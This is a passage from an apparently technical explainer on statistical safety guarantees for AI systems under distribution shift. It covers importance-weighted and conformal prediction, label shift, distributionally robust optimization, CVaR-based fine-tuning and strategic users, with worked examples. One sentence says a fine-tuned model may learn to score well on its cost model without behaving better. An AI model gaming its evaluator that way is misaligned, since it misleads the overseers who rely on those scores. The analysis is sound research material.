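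The proof concerns the average error over all random choices of weights, so it gives no bound for any single network. It also does not apply to trained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the center's summary of the work, explains that training can make specific higher-order departures from a Gaussian important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. The center hopes to collect this information during training. In 2025 it reported partial progress on two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer is trained.

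## Does a guarantee survive when the inputs change?

A guarantee covers only its reference distribution, so a change in what users ask can make a true bound false even if the system stays exactly the same. Suppose that 95 percent of the questions in an assistant's test are routine and 5 percent are medical. The assistant fails on 0.1 percent of the routine questions and 4 percent of the medical ones, so its failure probability is

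0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%.

A hospital then adopts the assistant, and half of the questions become medical. The failure probability is now

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.05%,

about seven times as high, although the assistant is no worse at either kind of question.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the right answer to any given input does not. Under label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a program that detects pneumonia from X-rays, trained when 0.1 percent of patients had the disease. During an outbreak, many more patients have it, but their X-rays look like those of earlier pneumonia patients. The two assumptions usually conflict. In an outbreak, the same cough is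 more likely to mean pneumonia, which covariate shift rules out.

The relation between inputs and answers can also change in ways that fit neither assumption. For example, when a regulator withdraws a drug, the right answer to an old question about it may change, and we need new labels to check whether the assistant's answer is still right.

### Reweighting the test

A tester who knows how the mix of questions has changed can reuse the old results. Each test case gets an importance weight, here its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. A routine question has a weight of 50/95, or 0.53, and a medical one has a weight of 50/5, or 10. Suppose the assistant failed on 1 of 950 routine questions and 2 of 50 medical ones. The weighted failure rate is

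(1 × 0.53 + 2 × 10) / 1,000 = 2.05%.

The estimate is much less precise than one from 1,000 fresh cases, because it depends almost entirely on the 50 medical questions. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size as

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / 5,263 ≈ 190.

The 1,000 old cases therefore give an estimate with about the same spread as 190 cases from the new mix would. It is not safe to use 190 in the rule of three. After a test with no failures, the rule would give an upper bound of 1.6 percent on the failure probability. But an assistant that failed on 5.9 percent of medical questions and no routine ones would have about a 5 percent chance of passing the whole test, and it would fail about 3 percent of the time in use.

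### Prediction sets under covariate shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, apply the same weights to conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction counts every calibration case equally when it sets the threshold. The weighted version gives calibration case i the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new input has a share too, and the method treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to 1 − α.

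The ordinary proof works because each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, that probability is proportional to the case's weight, so the proof still works if cases are counted by weight, and coverage is at least 1 − α.

The theorem requires that every input that can occur in use could also have occurred in calibration. Inputs that were possible but very rare in calibration make the prediction sets useless. If 1,000 calibration cases have weights that add up to 1,000, a new question with a weight above 111 makes up more than a tenth of the total once its own weight is included. With α = 10 percent, no finite threshold is then high enough, so the method must return every possible answer. The use distribution must also be fixed in advance, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out, so the theorem does not cover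 shifts that the system itself causes.

In practice nobody knows the weights exactly. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from inputs in use, which requires only the inputs, not their labels. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of being an input in use, its weight is p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant that cancels out. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using a shift they created themselves. With a target of 90 percent, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of cases. The weighted version covered 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated ones.

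Text has far more features than the five in each airfoil measurement, so a good classifier might separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, which would give every new prompt an infinite weight. Even with the airfoils, one of the two classifiers sometimes gave a probability of 100 percent, and Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its probabilities at 99 percent.

Weighted conformal prediction gives a guarantee that is an average over calibration sets. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses rejection sampling to give a guarantee with separate ε and δ. The method keeps a calibration case of weight w with probability w/b, where b is the largest possible weight. The kept cases are an i.i.d. sample from the new distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. In the assistant's test b is 10, and the tester would keep all 50 medical questions and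 about 50 of the 950 routine ones. If the assistant passed all 100, the upper bound would be 2.95 percent. This bound is valid, unlike the 1.6 percent computed from the effective sample size.

When the weights are uncertain, Park and colleagues compute an interval for each weight and use the worst case. They take the top of the interval for cases where the prediction set misses the right answer, and the bottom for all other cases. The intervals depend on an assumption about how smooth the two distributions are, and Park and colleagues set the degree of smoothness by hand.

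An experiment tested this on an image classifier with 345 labels. The calibration images came in six styles, but the images seen in deployment came in only one. The error limit was 10 percent. The table shows averages over 100 trials.

| Style in use | No correction: error (labels per set) | Weighted conformal: error (labels per set) | Park and colleagues: error (labels per set) |
|---|---|---|---|
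| Quick drawings | 6.9% (6) | 9.7% (4) | 6.7% (6) |
| Sketches | 14.2% (13) | 11.6% (19) | 7.8% (40) |
| Paintings | 15.9% (15) | 11.3% (30) | 7.6% (53) |
| Infographics | 36.3% (36) | 11.4% (165) | 7.8% (216) |

Weighted conformal prediction came close to the limit but exceeded it for three of these styles, probably because its weights were estimates. Park and colleagues' method stayed below the limit throughout. But on infographics, the classifier's top label was wrong 71 percent of the time, and a set with 216 of the 345 labels is of little use.

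### When class frequencies change

Under label shift, the weight depends on the right answer, which nobody has for new cases. Lipton and colleagues estimate the weights from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the pneumonia detector flags 90 percent of patients with the disease and 2 percent of the others. If it flags 6.4 percent of January's patients, the share q who have pneumonia must satisfy

0.9q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.064,

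so q is 5 percent. Pneumonia cases then have a weight of 5/0.1, or 50, and all others have a weight of about 0.95. With more classes, the method solves one such equation for each class.

The detector can be inaccurate as long as its error rates on each class stay the same. But the labeled data must include every class that appears in use, and the detector must respond differently to different classes. If it flagged 2 percent of both groups, q would drop out of the equation. A better detector cannot always fix this, because the classes themselves may be too alike. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) requires that no class's inputs look like a mixture of other classes' inputs, since otherwise different class frequencies could produce the same unlabeled data.

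Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use these weights in conformal prediction. The class of the new case is unknown, so their method tries each candidate label with that label's weight. Coverage is at least 1 − α if the weights are exact, but with estimated weights they prove this only as the sample size goes to infinity. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) gives a guarantee for finite samples. It puts an interval around each number in the equations, carries the intervals through to the weights, then uses rejection sampling as Park and colleagues do.

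A simpler option is to calibrate each class separately, as a hospital can do for each language. A method that covers 90 percent of every class also covers 90 percent of any mixture of classes, so it needs no weights. But a rare class may have too few examples to calibrate, since 1,000 patients with a pneumonia rate of 0.1 percent include only about one with the disease. All of these methods also need a fixed list of classes, so they suit diagnosis better than free-form conversation.

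### Bounds that need no weights

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Failure is one such event, so if the relation between inputs and failures stays the same, the failure probability in use is at most the failure probability in testing plus the distance between the two input distributions. For the assistant, the share of medical questions rises from 5 to 50 percent, so the distance is 45 percentage points and the bound is 45.3 percent. This is far above the true failure rate of 2.05 percent because the bound allows for the assistant failing on every added medical question.

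Total variation is therefore informative only for small shifts. To keep the failure probability below 0.4 percent, the distance could be at most about 0.1 percentage points, so new kinds of questions could replace only about one old question in a thousand. The distance is also hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical when the probability densities are unknown.

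Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use total variation to bound the loss of coverage. They choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually higher for recent cases. For independent cases,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 · Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(Zᵢ, Z), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ),

where TV(Zᵢ, Z) is the distance between the distributions that produced calibration case i and the new case. Suppose a hospital calibrates on its last 99 questions, and the distance grows by 0.1 points with each question further back. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 9.9 points. If each weight is 5 percent smaller than the next more recent one, the possible loss is 3.7 points. The sets may become larger or less stable, because fewer cases effectively determine the threshold.

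Unlike the weights for covariate shift, these weights cannot weaken the guarantee if the distribution has not changed. But the hospital has to assume how fast its questions drift to calculate the bound, and the bound is only as reliable as that assumption.

Comparing scores instead of whole cases gives a tighter bound, because many changes in the inputs do not affect the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. In one of its examples, the total variation bound allows a coverage loss of 2 and so guarantees nothing, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound still supports an interval with 90 percent coverage for large samples. Real shifts can be large enough to make both bounds useless. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution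 Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, found Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances between 0.68 and 0.96 on the tasks with the worst failures.

### Why unlabeled data cannot certify a system

A developer often has plenty of new inputs but no right answers for them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show how far such data can go. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound for every model in a given class is

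error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ.

The term ½d is the largest change between testing and use in how often two models from the class disagree. Developers can estimate it from unlabeled inputs, and it is never larger than the total variation distance. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class has on the two distributions. If testing error is 3 percent, ½d is 5 percent and λ is 2 percent, the error in use is at most 10 percent. But computing λ requires labels from the new distribution, so in practice developers have to assume it is small.

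No algorithm can avoid that assumption. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Labeled data come only from the odd-numbered points, but the classifier is used only on the even-numbered ones. A simple classifier that splits the line at a threshold would divide both sets in almost the same proportions. Suppose the odd points have the same labels in two possible worlds, but the even points are all labeled 1 in the first and all labeled 0 in the second. The developer sees the same data in both worlds. Any classifier's error rates on the even points in the two worlds add up to 100 percent, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

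Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because each input has a single right answer that never changes. Assuming it does not help, since no input appears in both testing and use. The proof extends to the case where λ is small and the divergence is large. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a developer without new labels needs both λ and the divergence to be small.

The same argument applies to certificates. Suppose testers have graded an assistant only on questions about adult doses, and parents then start asking about doses for children. The log of new questions and answers doesn't show whether the answers are right, so a valid bound has to allow for them being wrong. If testers instead graded the answers to 299 questions drawn at random from the new distribution and found them all correct, they could bound the failure probability at 1 percent without assuming anything about the shift.

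Training a network so that old and new inputs look alike internally does not guarantee that it will work on the new inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the error on the old data is small, yet the network fails on the new data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) describes settings where unlabeled inputs can replace most of the labels, but the total number of samples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases.

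### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

If the right answers arrive soon after each prediction, a system can correct itself without any model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a working rate αₜ that changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, set to 0.005. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

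The proof adds up the updates over n cases. Each intermediate αₜ cancels, leaving

(misses / n) − α = (α₁ − αₙ₊₁) / (γn).

The working rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. Because the rate stays in this range, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero as n grows. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the share of misses is within 18.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1.8 after 10,000.

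This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent chooses. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) nevertheless calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one, because it concerns only the average over the whole stream. With αₜ at 0.1, the method could miss 23 times in a row before the set had to contain every possible answer. If 1,000 easy cases had first raised αₜ to 0.6, it could miss 134 times in a row. A system that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time would also meet a 10 percent target, though its sets would be uninformative. A larger γ shortens the runs of misses but makes the size of the sets less stable.

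Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With fixed thresholds, coverage fell far below 90 percent in some periods, including during the 2008 financial crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. On the four stocks where fixed thresholds failed most clearly, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than would be expected by chance.

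Stock prices suit the method because the outcome is known the next day. Most medical answers are never checked, and a harmful one may not be discovered until months later. The guarantee would then cover only the checked answers. It would also hold only on average over time, so it would not protect a patient from harm during a bad stretch.

### Tests on language models

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the weighting approach to prompts. It estimates the weights from prompt embeddings and moderates them to keep the method stable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, the method had better coverage than the standard one when the subjects changed. This is encouraging, but calibration and grading are much easier with multiple-choice questions than in open conversation.

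*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses changes in the mix of known domains, as in the hospital example. Its method uses a classifier to infer each input's domain. The guarantee holds only if the classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies within many groups of inputs, which is a demanding condition. On a language task, both this method and standard conformal prediction came close to the target on average, but the standard method's results varied more.

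Coverage can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied changes in how a developer runs a model after calibration, including changes in temperature and quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They compared 12 configurations of eight models on four benchmarks. Calibrating and testing in the same configuration often substantially overstated the coverage the model achieved after a change, by an amount that depended on the model and the benchmark.

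Weighting the questions cannot fix this, because the same question now produces a different score. A developer who compresses a model therefore has to calibrate it again, even if the users and their questions have not changed.

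## Can a guarantee cover many distributions or the worst outcomes?

When nobody knows how the inputs will change, a developer can seek a guarantee for a whole set of distributions at once. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the model with the lowest mean loss under the least favorable distribution in the set:

min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ)],

where θ stands for the model's settings and 𝒬 for the set. If 𝒬 contains only the reference distribution, this is ordinary training. If it contains every distribution, only the worst input counts. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much a newspaper seller should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

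### Which changes fit in the set?

Many methods use a ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the one sampled. An f-divergence ball measures distance by the importance weights w = q/p:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)] ≤ ρ,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and ρ is the radius. With f(w) = w ln w, this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Such a ball can make old cases more or less common, but it cannot add a case that had no chance of occurring before. If the developer centers it on a finite sample, it contains only reweightings of that sample. A KL ball of this kind therefore never contains a continuous true distribution, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out.

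A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with cases that the original distribution lacks. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move between cases to turn one into the other. Suppose a question is at distance 1 from a rewording and at distance 20 from a question on another topic. A ball of radius 0.5 then allows new wording in half of the questions, or a new topic in one question out of 40. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the mean loss anywhere in the ball is at most K × 0.5 higher than under the original distribution. For language models K may be very large, because rewording a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer.

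A third option is the set of all mixtures of known groups. The worst mixture is always a single group, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. This set covers any change in how common the groups are, but not changes within a group or new groups.

The kind of set chosen greatly affects the guarantee. Suppose again that the assistant fails on 0.1 percent of routine questions and 4 percent of medical ones, and that medical questions go from 5 to 50 percent of the total. The true failure probability is then 2.05 percent. For each kind of set, the table shows the highest failure probability in the smallest set that contains this new mix.

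| Set | Size needed | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball | Radius 0.83 | 24% |
| All mixtures of routine and medical questions | n/a | 4% |
| All distributions with capped importance weights | Cap of 10 | 2.95% |

The KL ball gives such a high figure because it includes a distribution in which the failing questions, and only those, are 80 times as common. No real change in the hospital's patients would increase the frequency of those questions so selectively.

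### The average of the worst outcomes

The last row of the table is closely related to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 1 percent. Suppose, of 1,000 conversations, 990 have harm 0, nine have harm 10 and one has harm 1,000. The mean harm is 1,090 / 1,000 = 1.09. The worst 1 percent are the ten conversations with any harm, and their average harm is 1,090 / 10 = 109.

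Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that gives the CVaR of a loss L at fraction a without sorting the outcomes:

CVaR_a(L) = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / a }.

The number η is a threshold, and only the part of a loss above it counts. In the example, η = 10 gives 10 + 0.99 / 0.01 = 109, while η = 20 gives 118. A developer can adjust η and the model's settings together during training, which makes CVaR practical to minimize.

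CVaR at fraction a is also the highest mean loss under any distribution whose importance weights are at most 1/a. To prove this, take any such weights w, which average to 1. For every η,

E[wL] = η + E[w(L − η)] ≤ η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / a.

The inequality holds because w is never negative and never above 1/a. Choosing the best η shows that E[wL] is at most CVaR. Giving weight 1/a to the worst fraction a of outcomes and weight 0 to the rest produces a mean of exactly CVaR, so the limit is reached. (If several outcomes tie at the boundary, they share the remaining weight.)

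A limit on CVaR therefore also limits the mean harm in any subpopulation that is large enough. A group that makes up a share s of all cases corresponds to a weight of 1/s on its members and 0 on all other cases, which is within the cap if s is at least a. In the example, no group with at least 1 percent of the conversations can have a mean harm above 109, even if nobody identified that group in advance. A group with 0.1 percent of the conversations could still have a mean harm of 1,000.

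CVaR is worth computing only when losses are graded. If every failure has loss 1 and every success has loss 0, the CVaR over the worst fraction a of outcomes is p/a, capped at 1, where p is the failure probability, so it adds nothing to a bound on p.

### Does robust training work?

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a broader version of this point. For any f-divergence ball, a classifier's worst-case error rate rises with its ordinary error rate until it reaches 100 percent. Below that ceiling, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Developers usually train with a smoother loss than the error rate. With such a loss, robust training gives the same solution as ordinary training with a steeper loss, which mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. Hu and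 colleagues attributed the problem to the choice of loss and to the ball allowing too wide a range of distributions, and proposed adding structure to the set of distributions.

The result does not rule out gains with graded losses and limited models. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on handwritten digits mixed with a small share of typed ones. When a tenth of the images were typed, robust training cut the error on typed digits from 2.1 to 0.6 percent. When no images were typed, it cut that error only from 17.4 to 16.8 percent and raised the error on typed sixes. In these experiments, robust training raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points.

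Duchi and Namkoong also worked out how fast the error in estimating the worst-case loss shrinks as the sample size n grows. Suppose f grows like wᵏ for large weights, so that a smaller k permits more extreme reweighting. For k of 2 or more, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2), as it does for an ordinary mean. For k = 1.5 it shrinks like n^(−1/3), and for k = 1.25 like n^(−1/5). Halving the error takes 4, 8 or 32 times as much data, respectively. They proved that no method can improve on these rates in general, because the worst-case loss depends on rare cases that the sample has to contain.

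Groups give the set the structure that Hu and colleagues asked for. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained networks on data with misleading patterns. In one dataset, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a network can learn to recognize the water instead of the bird and then fail on waterbirds photographed on land. The table shows test accuracy.

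| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO stopped early | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI (logical relation of two sentences) | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

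Group DRO alone made no difference on CelebA and little on MultiNLI. A large network can fit every training example, so its training loss is close to zero in every group, leaving almost nothing to improve in the worst one. Regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, restores the differences in loss between groups. Early stopping is one form of regularization, and a strong penalty on large weights worked about as well on the two image datasets. Regularization without group DRO did not help. Ordinary training with early stopping classified only 6.7 percent of the worst Waterbirds group correctly.

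These are measured accuracies, so a certificate still needs a fresh test. For four known groups, a tester can run 3,000 trials in each and use a quarter of δ for each bound. If there are no failures, then with 95 percent confidence the failure probability is at most 0.15 percent in every group, and therefore in every mixture of them.

Developers have since applied group DRO to language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this approach raised first-attempt accuracy on the worst group of problems in the MATH benchmark from 33.9 to 39.6 percent. One difficulty is that the worst group changes as the model learns. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) addresses this with a method meant to be practical for large training runs, where more elaborate ways of adapting are too slow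 and use too much memory.

### Certifying the tail of a language model's outputs

A developer can also get a guarantee by choosing the system prompt, without changing the model. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for choosing among candidate prompts. It runs each prompt on the same sample of user queries, scores the answers, and computes an upper bound on every quantile of the loss at once. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so these bounds also give a bound on CVaR. The method keeps the prompts whose bounds are below a chosen limit, and the developer can then pick the most helpful one.

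One test compared 20 prompts for an 11-billion-parameter chatbot on 3,500 queries. The requirement was that at least 92.5 percent of answers have a toxicity score of at most 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. The most helpful prompt violated this requirement, but the prompt the method selected met it. The requirement limits value at risk, the loss that a stated fraction of cases does not exceed. It is the same as an ordinary 7.5 percent bound on the probability of failure, where failure means a score above 0.05, so it does not limit how toxic the remaining answers can be.

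Zollo and colleagues also extended the method to covariate shift, using estimated importance weights and rejection sampling. They had toxicity scores for ordinary queries and wanted a bound on the median toxicity for queries people had written to provoke harm. The uncorrected bound was 0.00078, slightly below the true median of 0.00083. The corrected bound, 0.0154, was valid but about 19 times the true median. A median is also a weak safety measure, since half the answers can be arbitrarily bad without changing it.

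Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, control CVaR by filtering answers:

1. Sample several answers to each calibration prompt, and have people rate how harmful each one is.
2. Score the same answers with an automatic judge. For each threshold λ, keep the answers that score below λ and record the worst human rating among them.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings over all the prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
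4. Choose the highest λ for which this upper limit, and the limit at every lower threshold, stays within the target.

In use, the system samples answers until one scores below λ. The guarantee holds even if the automatic judge is poor, but the system then discards more answers. With 10,000 prompts and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the method met its targets for the worst 10, 25 and 50 percent of outcomes. The "human" ratings in this experiment came from a toxicity classifier, and the automatic judge was a deliberately biased version of it, so the test provides little evidence about real disagreement between people and machines.

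The tightest version of the method assumes the estimate is approximately normal, which is guaranteed only as the number of prompts grows. The assumption is reasonable for the worst 10 percent of 6,000 calibration prompts, but risky further out in the tail. In the example with a CVaR of 109, a new sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance of containing none with harm 1,000. If such a sample contained nine with harm 10, the estimated CVaR would be 9 and the 95 percent upper limit about 14. Chen and colleagues also describe versions that are valid for any sample size but have wider margins.

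### Fine-tuning against bad outcomes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model to increase its mean reward, in which good answers can offset terrible ones. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, optimize CVaR instead. They start with all the answers in each batch and gradually narrow the training to those with the lowest rewards. Starting with only the worst answers would give the model too few good examples to learn from.

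They tested this on GPT-2, which had to continue text without toxicity or complete film reviews positively. On the most toxic prompts in one dataset, the average safety score rose from 1.69 with ordinary RLHF to 2.06. On the most negative reviews, the sentiment score rose from −1.16 to −0.44, but results varied so much across three training runs that this gain is uncertain. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary reviews.

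A developer has to choose the fraction a before such training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes this fraction as an extra input, so an operator can change it after training. The table shows harmlessness scores for a 70-million-parameter model, where higher is better.

| Training | Average over worst 20% of answers | Average over worst 80% of answers |
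|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fixed at the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10 percent gave better scores in both columns here, with no visible trade-off. On film reviews there seemed to be a trade-off, though the scores varied too much between runs to be sure. The automatic cost model that produced all of these scores also guided the training, so the trained model may have learned to get good scores from it without behaving better. A separate language model used as a judge gave broadly similar rankings.

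Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. This gives extra weight to bad answers caused by the model's randomness, but not to rare prompts on which the model fails. System A from earlier fails on 0.1 percent of runs whatever the prompt, while system B always fails on 0.1 percent of prompts. At a = 1 percent, their objective gives A a loss of 10 percent and B a loss of 0.1 percent. Pooling all prompts and answers before averaging the worst 1 percent would give both a loss of 10 percent, which seems better for a safety guarantee.

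Other methods train models to be robust to changes in prompts or in people's preferences, but they don't certify the finished model. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, made both the reward model and the fine-tuning robust to new prompts. Accuracy on two unfamiliar datasets improved on average, most clearly on reasoning. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the collected preferences as the center of the set of possible distributions, and reports gains when preferences shift.

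### How large should the set be?

The radius can shrink as the sample grows if it only has to account for the difference between a finite sample and its source. It has to stay fixed if it is meant to cover distribution shift, because more data from last year does not make next year's users more similar to last year's.

Duchi and Namkoong know of no general rule for the second case and suggest two heuristics. A developer can split the data into different groups, for example by the value of the outcome, and choose the radius that gives the best performance on the worst group. Or the developer can collect a small sample from a population known to be harder than average and use it to tune the radius. Both heuristics use past variation to anticipate future change. *TPO* (2026), a method for training on preferences, uses separate radii for the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences, which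 helps if a developer expects some of these to change more than others.

A radius that is too small excludes the real shift, while one that is too large makes the developer give up ordinary performance to guard against implausible distributions. For a certificate, a cap on importance weights or a list of groups seems better than a KL ball, because people who know the hospital can discuss whether any kind of question might become ten times as common, but few could say whether a KL divergence of 0.83 is realistic.

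### Harms that are missing from the data

Importance weighting cannot account for a harm that never appears in the sample, whatever the cap on the weights, because any weight multiplied by a count of zero is zero. The sample of 1,000 conversations without the one severe case gives an estimated CVaR of about 9, and no choice of η changes that estimate.

A valid bound has to allow for harms the sample may have missed. If none of the 1,000 conversations has a harm above 10, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3 percent of all conversations could have one. These would make up about 30 percent of the worst 1 percent. If harm can never exceed 1,000, CVaR is then at most about 306 with 95 percent confidence. If harm can reach a million, the same sample gives a bound of about 299,000. The bound depends almost entirely on the largest possible harm, which the tester has to assume.

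## What happens when users adapt to the system?

Some distribution shifts would happen without an AI assistant, as when an outbreak changes the mix of patients at a hospital. Others happen because of the assistant, so the distribution in use depends on which model the developer releases. Ordinary users, people seeking a favorable decision, and attackers can all cause this second kind of shift, but each group breaks a different assumption.

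### Users, applicants and attackers

Ordinary users change what they ask once they learn what a system can do. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture using a randomly assigned image generator, without being told which one they had. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 percent longer than people with the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of the improvement in quality, and the other half came from changes in people's prompts.

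A developer who tests a new model on the old model's log measures the wrong distribution. The right answer to each question stays the same, though, so the developer can get a valid bound by grading a fresh random sample once usage has settled.

An applicant may change an input to get a favorable decision, for example by changing their number of credit lines before asking for a loan. If this doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay, the same input now corresponds to a different risk of default. The covariate shift assumption then fails, so reweighting old cases doesn't help.

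Attackers search for inputs on which the system fails, which breaks the assumption that inputs are a random sample. If a system always fails on certain inputs, as system B did earlier, an attacker who knows one of them can submit it every time and get a failure rate of 100 percent, however small the failure probability p is. The certificate is still true, because it covers only ordinary inputs. Even if p were zero, the system could still fail on inputs that ordinary users never type. The methods for known shifts don't help either, because if p is one in a million, an attacker who submits only failing inputs makes them a million times as common.

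A small failure probability p slows down someone who tries ordinary inputs at random, because they need 1/p attempts on average to find the first failure. But p only measures how often failing inputs come up among ordinary ones. If the failing inputs share a recognizable pattern, a deliberate search may find one in far fewer attempts.

The applicant and the attacker also have different aims. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that a good student and a good college both gain from an admission, so a zero-sum game is a poor model of applicants. It fits an attacker better. An applicant will also stop when the effort outweighs the value of the decision, and the designer can use that limit in calculations.

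### A credit cutoff that applicants know

Hardt and colleagues describe a school that finds that children from homes with many books do better. If the school used the number of books at home for admissions, parents could buy many books and leave them unread. In their model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if the gain exceeds the cost.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth $500 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $10 to obtain. An applicant with score x below the cutoff t will raise it if

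10 × (t − x) < 500,

which means anyone less than 50 points short. There is no reason to go past the cutoff, so these applicants all end up exactly on it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) derives the same pattern for any cost that increases with the size of the change.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applicants originally score at least 600, and that 3 percent of this group would default. Another 200 score between 551 and 599, and 15 percent of them would default.

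| Cutoff | Applicants who raise their scores | Original scores of borrowers | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, before applicants know it | None | 600 and above | 3% |
| 600, after applicants know it | 551–599 | 551 and above | 6% |
| 649, after applicants know it | 600–648 | 600 and above | 3% |

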